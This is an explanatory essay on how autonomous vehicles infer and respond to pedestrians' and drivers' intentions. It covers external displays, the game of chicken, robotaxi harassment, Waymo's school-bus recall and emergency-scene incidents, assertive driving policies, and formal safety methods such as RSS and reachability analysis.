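Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is meant to limit this risk. According to Lee and Domeyer's summary, displays should agree with the vehicle's motion, avoid giving advice and use no more than three messages. The guidance takes no position on whether cars need displays. The objection to advice is that a car can't guarantee that the rest of the road is safe. Large and colleagues note that the British Highway Code likewise tells drivers not to wave pedestrians across.

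Displays can also use an estimate of the pedestrian's intention. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, propose one that lights up only when the car and the pedestrian seem to need help. Their software works out what constant acceleration would bring the pedestrian to the point where the two paths cross at the same moment as the car:

acceleration = 2 × (distance − speed × *T*) / *T*²

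Here *T* is the time the car will take to get there, and the distance and speed are the pedestrian's. Suppose the car is three seconds away and the pedestrian is walking at 1.4 metres a second. A pedestrian six metres from that point would have to accelerate at 0.4 metres per second squared to arrive at the same time as the car, and will probably let the car go first. A pedestrian two metres away would have to decelerate at about 0.5 metres per second squared, and will probably cross first. The software makes the same calculation for the car, so it can detect a stand-off in which both seem likely to wait.

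Sun and colleagues fitted the dividing line between crossing and waiting to 275 encounters filmed by drones, and it classified about 95 per cent of the sampled moments correctly. Some of those moments presumably came late in an encounter, when the outcome was obvious. The line is a very simple goal model, since it uses only positions and speeds to infer who means to go first. In virtual reality, people crossed faster with this display than with one that switched on at a fixed distance, and they looked at this one for less time.

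Another option is to make the car's movement clearer. Lee and Domeyer cite a simulator study by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which drivers moved sideways towards a pedestrian when giving way and away when not. Li (2025), in *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, applies the idea to bottlenecks, where the road is too narrow for two oncoming vehicles to pass at once and traffic rules may not settle who goes first. The experiment varied the approaching car's sideways position and its display. It measured how often human drivers went ahead when that car yielded, how often they gave way when it did not, and how quickly they decided. This is a more demanding test than the one in Nottingham because it includes cars that don't yield, and a useful signal must show people when to wait as well as when to go.

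Not every movement works as a signal. In an overtaking experiment that Lee and Domeyer also review, brief decelerations had no effect on the gaps drivers accepted, perhaps because the drivers couldn't perceive them.

### The game of chicken

All these experiments record how people treat a car they have rarely or never encountered before. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, asks what people will do once they know how the car behaves. Crossing the road is a version of the game of chicken, in which two players head towards each other and the one who gives way loses. If neither gives way, the result is much worse than losing, at least for the pedestrian. If a car always yields, a pedestrian who knows this can win every time by carrying on.

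Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit costs 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the car fails to yield, then:

value of stepping out = (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If one human driver in 100 would fail to stop, stepping out is worth about −9 and the pedestrian waits. If the figure for an AV is one in 100,000, stepping out is worth 0.99 and the pedestrian goes. Better prediction doesn't solve this problem, because even if the car predicts that the pedestrian is about to step out, its best response is still to brake.

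How confident a pedestrian must be that the car will yield depends heavily on how bad being hit would be. Someone who would save ten seconds by crossing first, and who considers being hit as bad as losing four months, should step out only if fewer than about one car in a million would fail to yield. Very few people have good reason to be that confident in any vehicle. The chance of yielding also depends on distance, because no car can yield to someone who steps out too close for it to stop. So the argument applies mainly to pedestrians who trust the car a great deal and leave it room to brake.

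In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for city planners, Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball also thought that AVs might help cities move towards neighbourhoods designed for walking, although their disadvantage in traffic might put people off using them.

The obvious solution is a car that doesn't always yield. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried such a model, called Sequential Chicken, on a real vehicle. In the model, the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow, and each choice is partly random. The probability of slowing rises as they get closer but never reaches 100%, so the pedestrian always faces some chance that the car will keep going.

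With the numbers above, the car would have to hit about one in every thousand people who stepped out in front of it, which no operator could defend. Soni and Fox point to a milder threat, since people dislike a vehicle coming too close. Suppose crossing first saves one second and a close approach feels as bad as losing three seconds. The same formula then gives a threshold of 1 in 4, so the car would have to press on much more often, but it could stop before touching anyone.

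In one experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle that moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second. They had to place one foot in each floor tile, which slowed them to match the vehicle. A passenger could cut the vehicle's power by releasing a hand-held switch. When the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57 per cent of the time. People became more likely to give way as they got closer, much as the model predicts. The model fitted best when the penalty for a collision was equal to only three seconds of delay.

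That is far too low for a real collision. People may have been protecting their personal space, or they may have trusted the passenger. Three emergency stops involved people who later said they had been testing the passenger's reactions. Soni and Fox also didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yielded, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the threat saved.

### Do people take advantage?

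People's stated intentions support Millard-Ball's argument better than their behavior does. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a survey of 493 Australians who said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. But it also describes a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people started later and took longer to cross in front of AVs. They did accept shorter gaps when an AV gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far lane, so the AV's caution may have drawn them into danger from the other car.

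Recordings of real traffic also give the prediction little support so far. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians yielded in 46 per cent of avoidance events with AVs, compared with 37 per cent with human drivers. If people were exploiting the cars, we would expect them to yield less often to AVs. The result suggests they are more wary of AVs. However, the AVs and human drivers were moving at different speeds, which could affect who gave way. And since the study covers dangerous encounters, it may miss pedestrians who stepped out with plenty of room.

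*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) found 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a vehicle turning left, nine with AVs and 14 with human drivers. AVs were a small minority of the vehicles, so their share of these cases was disproportionately high. The human drivers often slowed earlier, which may have shown pedestrians that the drivers would yield, while the AVs kept a steadier speed. If that explanation is right, the pedestrians facing AVs hesitated because they didn't realize they could cross first.

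The evidence is stronger for drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when dealing with an AV. The experimenters attributed this to drivers exploiting the AV's defensive style. The paper also cites two studies that found shorter following distances behind AVs. Close following alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because a driver may find a smooth, predictable car easier to follow. But a low-speed misjudgement is less dangerous for a driver than for a pedestrian, so by Millard-Ball's reasoning drivers should be the first to take advantage of AVs.

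This evidence suggests that cars that always yield haven't yet led large numbers of pedestrians to step in front of them at will, though it doesn't show what people will do after years of living with robotaxis. Operators have since made their cars more assertive, which weakens the premise that the cars always yield.

San Francisco has had gridlock involving robotaxis, but for a different reason. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a letter in which the city's mayor said that Waymo's cars struggled with growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians on the evening of the fireworks. By the end of the show, the mayor wrote, the cars had stopped in traffic lanes and were blocking key streets. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. A crowd can immobilise a cautious car just by continuing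 to walk, even if nobody is playing chicken with it.

### Stopping the car on purpose

Some people do exploit the cars' caution, though not to save time. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) describe behaviour, ranging from playful to aggressive, that they filmed around a hidden-driver car. They call it "griefing", an online gaming term for harassing other players. Large and colleagues cite a similar study in Mexico, where some pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors.

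Stern writes in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* that police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 incidents during Waymo's early tests there. People threw rocks, punctured a tyre, swerved towards the cars and in one case pointed a gun. In San Francisco in 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a robotaxi. According to Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non Profit* (2023), the group objected to companies keeping the benefits of the technology while the public dealt with the downsides.

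The consequences for a passenger can be serious. Barmann describes how two people attacked a stationary Waymo car in San Francisco one night in May 2026 while someone was in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, as the attackers shattered the windscreen, the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

These cases don't fit the payoffs in the game of chicken. A protester with a cone wants to make the car stop, and gains nothing by crossing first. But the protester and the impatient pedestrian both rely on the fact that the car will almost certainly not drive into them.

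### Better inference, firmer driving or enforcement?

Inferring people's intentions better would help a car deal with those who don't want to delay it. If the car can tell that someone is waiting for a bus, it doesn't need to slow down for them, and if it detects that a pedestrian is hesitating, it can brake earlier to make its plan clear. Better inference would help much less with pedestrians who step out because they know the car will stop. Even if the car could infer their intentions perfectly, they could still rely on it to stop.

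A firmer driving policy would have the car keep a steady speed while a pedestrian is still on the kerb and brake only if the pedestrian commits to crossing. This would give people a reason to wait without threatening to hit them. The car would need good brakes and a reliable forecast of when a person has committed, but it may not need to know why. However, firmer driving can also confuse people. When Rothenbücher's driver moved off again after stopping, some pedestrians no longer knew what the car was doing, which is dangerous if they are already in the road.

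Enforcement gives the other person more to lose. In the earlier calculation, a one in ten chance of a fine that feels like a loss of 20 means an average loss of 2, which outweighs the gain of 1 from crossing first. But police can't watch every kerb, and at many crossings the pedestrian has priority anyway. Street design may be more effective there. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024), which surveyed how people expect to cross in front of such cars, recommends that cities use design measures already known to work.

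Enforcement is the natural remedy for vandalism and assault, and the cars' cameras ought to make it easier. In 2025, San Francisco police arrested a suspect who then faced a felony vandalism charge over four incidents involving Waymo cars. But after the attack in May 2026, Waymo refused to give the passenger its video, and Barmann reports that police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges.

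A car that recognised hostile intent might drive away from an attack, but if it misjudged someone who was merely in the way, it would drive at them. It would be safer to start with a horn that the passenger can sound and remote staff who can see what is happening and move the car.

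## Does safe driving require knowing unwritten rules and gestures?

People in traffic often know from a law or convention who should go first, without guessing at anyone's intentions. At an American four-way stop, cars must by law cross in the order they arrive, and the car on the right goes first if there is a conflict. Most drivers follow these rules, but they also have an accepted way of breaking them.

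In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Cefkin and Vinkhuyzen, social scientists who worked with engineers on Nissan's self-driving cars, describe a practice they call piggybacking. Suppose a blue car reaches a junction before a yellow one but can't move because a red car is crossing in front of it. The yellow car has a clear path, so it goes at the same time as the red one. Other drivers accept the yellow car going out of turn because the blue car couldn't have gone anyway.

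The engineers readily accepted the idea. Their software already tracked the order in which cars arrived and whether the path was clear, so it only needed a rule for when to ignore the order. A car with that rule follows a convention without representing what the driver of the blue car wants.

An AV can also infer a driver's intention correctly and still break a convention. On Wann's narrow street, parked cars leave room for one vehicle at a time, and drivers take turns. Suppose it is the waiting driver's turn, but the next oncoming car is an AV, and its software correctly infers that this driver is timid and will hold back if the AV keeps coming. If the AV goes ahead, nobody crashes, but it has taken the other driver's turn. A planner that used good predictions only to save time would do this routinely.

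Drivers also rely on ordinary knowledge that is neither law nor convention. Cefkin and Vinkhuyzen show a picture, taken from a moving car in California, of a woman stepping into the road from behind a parked car. She is walking round to the driver's door, which faces the traffic, though her movement alone suggests a hazard. In another sequence, two women step off the kerb, stop and start pointing, and a waiting driver realises that they aren't about to cross and drives on. Cefkin and Vinkhuyzen, whom engineers were asking for diagrams of pedestrian states, worry that something social is lost when such scenes are broken down into posture, gaze and position. A network trained on a vast number of whole scenes might instead learn what people near a parked car usually do next.

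### Self-driving cars on video

Companies publish little about how their cars behave in awkward moments, so Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has studied videos other people posted online. For *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), Brown and Laurier used clips of Google's self-driving car and of Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver, to see how people interpreted the cars' movements. According to Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist*, the cars in Brown's early clips mostly behaved well but got several social situations badly wrong.

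A larger study followed in 2023, when Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing. As a self-driving car slows, the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The car starts moving just as the family starts to cross, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that it's a self-driving car.

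Brown says this resembles the main problem the team found, which is that the cars fail to interpret the signals people give them. If the car had interpreted the wave correctly, it would have driven on and the second misunderstanding would not have happened. After 11 seconds, though, the family reasonably assumed the stationary car was giving way and stepped out in front of it. The car could have avoided this danger more simply, by detecting their movement and staying still, even if it couldn't interpret a wave.

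Even between people, a wave doesn't always decide who goes first. Cefkin and Vinkhuyzen photographed a pedestrian at a four-way stop who held her partner back and waved a driver on. The driver waved back, and the pedestrians crossed.

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that they take a very long time to set off at four-way stops. Sometimes they move at the same time as another car, then stop again. Both the hesitation and the second stop leave other drivers unsure whether they are going. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who works on the same project, rode self-driving shuttle buses and filmed what happened when they stopped suddenly. Pelikan argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode" and that a vehicle should go promptly when people make room for it, because stopping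 to show uncertainty can create new problems.

Some driverless cars also tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as their software detects a problem, according to Brown in The Conversation's *Driverless cars*.

Brown concludes that a self-driving system must be able to understand social interactions on the road. The videos are good evidence that other people treat a stop as a signal, and that a car which stops whenever it is unsure will keep sending the wrong signal. They don't show how often this happens, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload, and the researchers looked for moments when something went wrong. They also don't show how much understanding a car would need to do better. Brown names timing as one of the main challenges, and a car that simply decided faster at a four-way stop would avoid much of the confusion there.

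### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. All 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken this written rule, even though a driver can follow it without knowing what the children or the bus driver intend.

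In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus and past its extended stop arm. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought, correctly, that similar incidents had probably happened before. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

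Waymo explained the cause that December in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way while the stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault, but of no collisions.

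This case complicates the claim that modelling intentions makes cars safer. The fault appeared when Waymo changed how its software predicted intentions, and the cars broke an important rule to keep out of a stationary bus's way. The predictions were presumably poor, so the case doesn't show that accurate inference is dangerous, but it does show why some rules should override any inference about what others want. Waymo's updated software follows this principle, as it no longer prioritizes keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped while the bus's lights are flashing.

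Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the fix was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by late January, including one on 12 January.

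The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed that incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past in the lane next to the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. The software had correctly treated the scene as doubtful, and the error came from a human who presumably understood the purpose of a school bus.

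In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The incidents clearly didn't stop, but they could still have become rarer, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the update is much longer. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is somewhat reassuring, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations, including the first incident that Waymo traced to the original fault, don't lead to a citation.

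### Police, firefighters and ambulances

A police officer directing traffic can wave a car through a red light or hold it at a green one. Ordinary road users seldom gesture to each other, but a car must obey an officer's gestures. It has to recognise that the officer overrides the lights and work out whether a raised palm is meant for its own lane or the one beside it. To do that, the car needs to make a simple inference about whom the officer is addressing, but it doesn't need a model of what the officer believes.

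There is little public evidence about how well robotaxis handle unwritten rules and gestures. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a video of a Waymo car turning left into oncoming traffic, apparently because it had a green arrow while police were directing the junction. The car reversed after an officer walked up to it. One clip from a passing driver isn't enough to establish whether this is common.

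More incidents have been recorded at emergency scenes. *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), compiled by the transport union body TTD, includes a Waymo car that kept driving where firefighters were working and nearly ran over them and their hose. It also quotes San Francisco officials who told the state regulator that another incident had slowed the fire department's response to a fire in which people were hurt. Unions have an interest in collecting such cases, but the list draws on press reports and official filings.

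*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation. CNN's reporters reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, driven into floods or hindered emergency crews. San Francisco residents described close calls between Waymo cars and crossing guards, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March.

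Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true, but most rides never go near a shooting or a fire. A more useful figure would be how often a car that reaches an emergency scene handles it badly, and we can't calculate that from the number of incidents and the number of rides.

A human driver confused by a row of fire engines can open the window and ask what to do. When a Waymo car gets stuck, it makes a controlled stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, while remote staff look at its sensor data. According to InsideEVs, the staff can suggest a route but can't steer the car, so Waymo may have to send a team to collect it. Stopping is only low-risk if the car stops somewhere sensible, and during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in live lanes. A legal scholar wrote afterwards for Stanford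 CIS, a centre for internet law, that a car arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4 if it stops in live traffic to wait for remote help where a human driver wouldn't stop.

California has started holding companies responsible for this. In late 2025 its police still couldn't cite a car with no driver, but Maxwell reports that the state has since adopted rules that let them cite the operator. The rules also allow emergency geofencing, in which officials electronically mark areas for the cars to avoid. This could work better than improving the cars' ability to read gestures, because a firefighter handling a hose has no time to signal to them.

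From 2028, another law, SB 1246, will allow fines when robotaxis block first responders. The threshold is 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). That gives companies a reason to recover stranded cars promptly, but much less reason to deal with a car that hesitates in front of an ambulance for two minutes, which could matter more to the patient.

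### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo's cars used to be known for extreme politeness. A regular passenger told the Wall Street Journal that she once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, says in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco.

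Bindley describes two Waymo cars zigzagging between lanes in a tunnel, and another that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian on a crossing had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made a U-turn in front of them at a no-U-turn sign, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker.

The U-turn follows no convention that would excuse it, but another incident Bindley describes may be different. A Waymo car at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. The article presents this as selfish, but it looks very much like piggybacking, which Cefkin and Vinkhuyzen recommended as a way to keep traffic moving.

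Ludwick's own example is a delivery truck that has stopped in the lane. The law forbids drivers to cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and most people would go round the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. Many specialists would probably accept this. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about an AV stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first, but were flexible about following the law to the letter when that would defeat more important aims. Crossing the line to give a cyclist plenty of room can be safer than squeezing past within the lane.

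Rolling stops are harder to defend. Many Californians slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, and a San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo do this. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely. The resident makes rolling stops herself and dislikes waiting behind a Waymo that stops in an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when a rolling stop is safe.

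Copying human drivers' rolling stops could prevent some rear-end crashes, because a driver who expects the car in front to roll through may hit it if it stops. An AV can also watch every direction at once, so skipping the pause may be less risky for it than for a human driver. However, a rolling stop leaves a pedestrian at the corner unsure whether the car will yield. If a company programs rolling stops, thousands of cars will also make them, including at junctions where a careful local driver never would.

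Futurism objects that human-like driving weakens the safety case for robotaxis. That would be true if the cars were copying dangerous human habits, such as running red lights, which Futurism includes among the reported behaviours, but going round a delivery truck doesn't support the objection. Waymo's good overall injury record can't settle the dispute, because it combines miles driven before and after the change. A useful test would compare crashes and near misses at the same junctions under the old and new software.

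### Which failures put people in danger?

In the most dangerous failures, a car moved when it should have stayed still. The family had to jump back onto the pavement, firefighters were nearly run over, and a Waymo car drove past a school bus while a student was in the road. Nobody was hit in the school-bus incidents, but children who trust the stop arm may cross without looking, so the lack of collisions so far is only somewhat reassuring.

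A car that waits too long at a four-way stop or behind a delivery truck usually just delays people. Other drivers may take risks to get around it, but the video studies don't measure how often. In an emergency, though, a stationary car can endanger someone far away, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind it.

Knowing unwritten rules would have helped most with the delays. To avoid the more dangerous mistakes, the cars mainly needed to recognise the scene and follow a simple rule, such as staying stopped until a school bus's stop arm folds away or keeping clear of people fighting a fire. Recognising the scene can be difficult, and in Austin a human assistant got it wrong, but a more detailed model of what the bus driver wanted would not have made the right response any clearer.

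## Can a car be safe without predicting what people intend?

A car that stays behind a school bus's stop arm protects the children without predicting what any of them intends to do. Some engineers have tried to extend this approach to all driving through worst-case planning, in which the car allows for anything people might do within assumed physical or legal limits. As long as people stay within those limits, it doesn't matter why a driver brakes or a pedestrian turns.

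The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a mathematical proof of safety because test driving takes so long to provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. At an average of 30 mph, an AV would need to drive about 30 million miles to show that it was as safe, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. Testing would have to start again whenever the AV's planning software changed.

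RSS doesn't promise that the car will never crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The aim is that the car should never cause a crash, and should make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
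- Don't insist on your right of way. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction.
- Take care where you can't see.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### How far behind is safe?

The rule about the vehicle in front becomes a formula for the minimum following distance:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* is the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time *ρ* before it starts braking, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car might brake at up to *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum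 distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) before then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres, which the rear car covers in 1.7 seconds. Much of this distance comes from assuming the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. If neither car could brake harder than 4 m/s², 11.6 metres would be enough.

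If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The gap was safe the moment before, so the car has room to stop, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. This proves that the rear car will never hit the front one, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked this part of RSS with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof.

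The rear car doesn't need to guess what the driver in front intends, because a gap of 25.7 metres is enough whatever makes that driver brake. RSS has similar formulas for sideways distance and for cars that meet at junctions. A car using RSS works out the limits for each road user separately and obeys the strictest.

### Blame and safety

In RSS, road users are responsible for a crash if they failed to respond to danger as the rules require. If everybody can see everybody else, there would be no collisions as long as everyone followed the rules. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* concludes that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is true if "cause" is meant in the RSS sense and the car senses its surroundings correctly, but the car could still hit people.

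Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a zebra crossing. Under RSS, a car with a green light may approach at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has room to stop, but it isn't responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out too late for that. A careful human driver who saw the pedestrian staring at a phone might have slowed down in advance. RSS allows a car to do this but doesn't require it, so a car could follow every rule and still injure more people than a careful driver would.

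### Everywhere another road user could go

Reachability analysis is a more general method. The software computes everywhere another road user could be at each moment over the next few seconds, given limits on how they can move. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² will be between 11 and 16 metres further on after one second, and between 14 and 34 metres after two. If it can also change lanes, the area it might occupy spreads sideways.

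An AV is safe if it stays out of all these areas. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the idea in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The guarantee covers only the kinds of behaviour included in the model.

Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) published a fuller system in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, it looks three to six seconds ahead and calculates every movement that others could make while obeying the traffic rules. The car may follow a route only if the software has also found an emergency manoeuvre. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a doctoral thesis, explains the procedure, which the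 car repeats several times a second or every few tenths of a second:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a path.
2. The software computes the areas that other road users could legally reach.
3. It looks for a fallback that branches off the proposed path a moment later, avoids all those areas and ends in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely.
4. If it finds a fallback, the car drives the next short stretch of the proposed path. Otherwise, the car carries out the previous fallback, which is still safe because it already allowed for anything that others could legally have done since.

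This makes worst-case planning less cautious than it sounds. In one scene that Pek's team recorded in Munich, the AV was planning to move into the left lane ahead of a vehicle coming up from behind. If that vehicle had accelerated to the speed limit, completing the lane change would have caused a crash. The software let the AV start anyway, because it could still swerve back into the right lane. The gap was still big enough 0.6 seconds later, and the AV completed the manoeuvre without ever having to predict whether the other driver would accelerate.

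### Testing the guarantee

TUM's researchers tested the system in simulations built from their Munich recordings. Althoff reported that it prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. Pek's thesis describes 127 experiments with a BMW on a fenced track, some with simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The car stayed safe throughout, even when the planner proposing its path randomly ignored obstacles.

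Pek also tested a planner that ignored all other road users, using a recording of a left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. The safety software stopped the car at the junction, then let it turn when the way was clear. The car braked as hard as 6 m/s² but waited less than two seconds. This is good evidence that a car can avoid collisions even if the software choosing its path doesn't take people into account. But road users in a recording can't react to the car, so the test doesn't show how a driver close behind would have coped with the braking.

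Pek recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards to find out how often the software would intervene. On the trip with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks in 21 minutes and would have intervened after 101 of them. That is 1.6 per cent of the checks, or almost five interventions a minute, although some came in clusters. Pek judged 47 of the interventions justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely or the sensor data were uncertain. The other 54 were unnecessary. Fourteen happened when the software failed to solve its equations, seven came from a single car that turned into a parking area missing from the map, and 33 happened because the software didn't account for right-of-way rules.

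In another experiment, 31 people in a driving simulator tried a cruise control system with and without the safety software. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five dangerous situations. But the ordinary version did not account for cars that were cutting in, while the version with the software received information about them, so the software's safety checks may explain only part of the difference.

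### Where assumptions about people return

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody could drive while allowing for the extreme worst case. If the front car in the earlier example might stop dead, the safe distance would rise from 25.7 to 39.8 metres, and the rear car would have to treat every moving car as if it were parked. A low value of *B* lets traffic flow but leaves the rear car at risk from any car that brakes harder than that. They therefore want regulators to set values such as *B*. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

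The engineering organisation IEEE has published a standard, IEEE 2846, on which assumptions a car may make about other road users. It lists a minimum set of behaviours that developers must consider in their safety models, based on what experience suggests is "reasonably foreseeable". IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) contrasts this approach with requiring a car to allow for others jumping sideways into the road at any moment. According to IEEE, an amendment in 2025 added lane changes and more types of road user.

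Engineers choose these assumptions in advance, and the car applies them to everybody in the same situation, so they aren't inferences about any one person's intentions. Choosing them well still takes knowledge of how people behave. Human drivers get that knowledge from daily experience, according to an IEEE white paper.

Right of way requires more, because a car on a main road can keep its speed when another car approaches from a side road only if it assumes that the other driver will stop. Priority can also depend on where each driver is going. Pek excluded right-of-way rules from the software because they require knowledge of what road users intend to do. In one of the 33 unnecessary interventions, the recorded car was about to turn right, and an oncoming car could have turned left into the same road. The software had to allow for that turn, even though the oncoming driver would have had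 to give way. The only intention that matters here is which road the driver means to take, and a turn indicator often shows that. When the route is unknown, RSS makes the car satisfy the rules for every route the other driver might take, which is safe but may delay the car.

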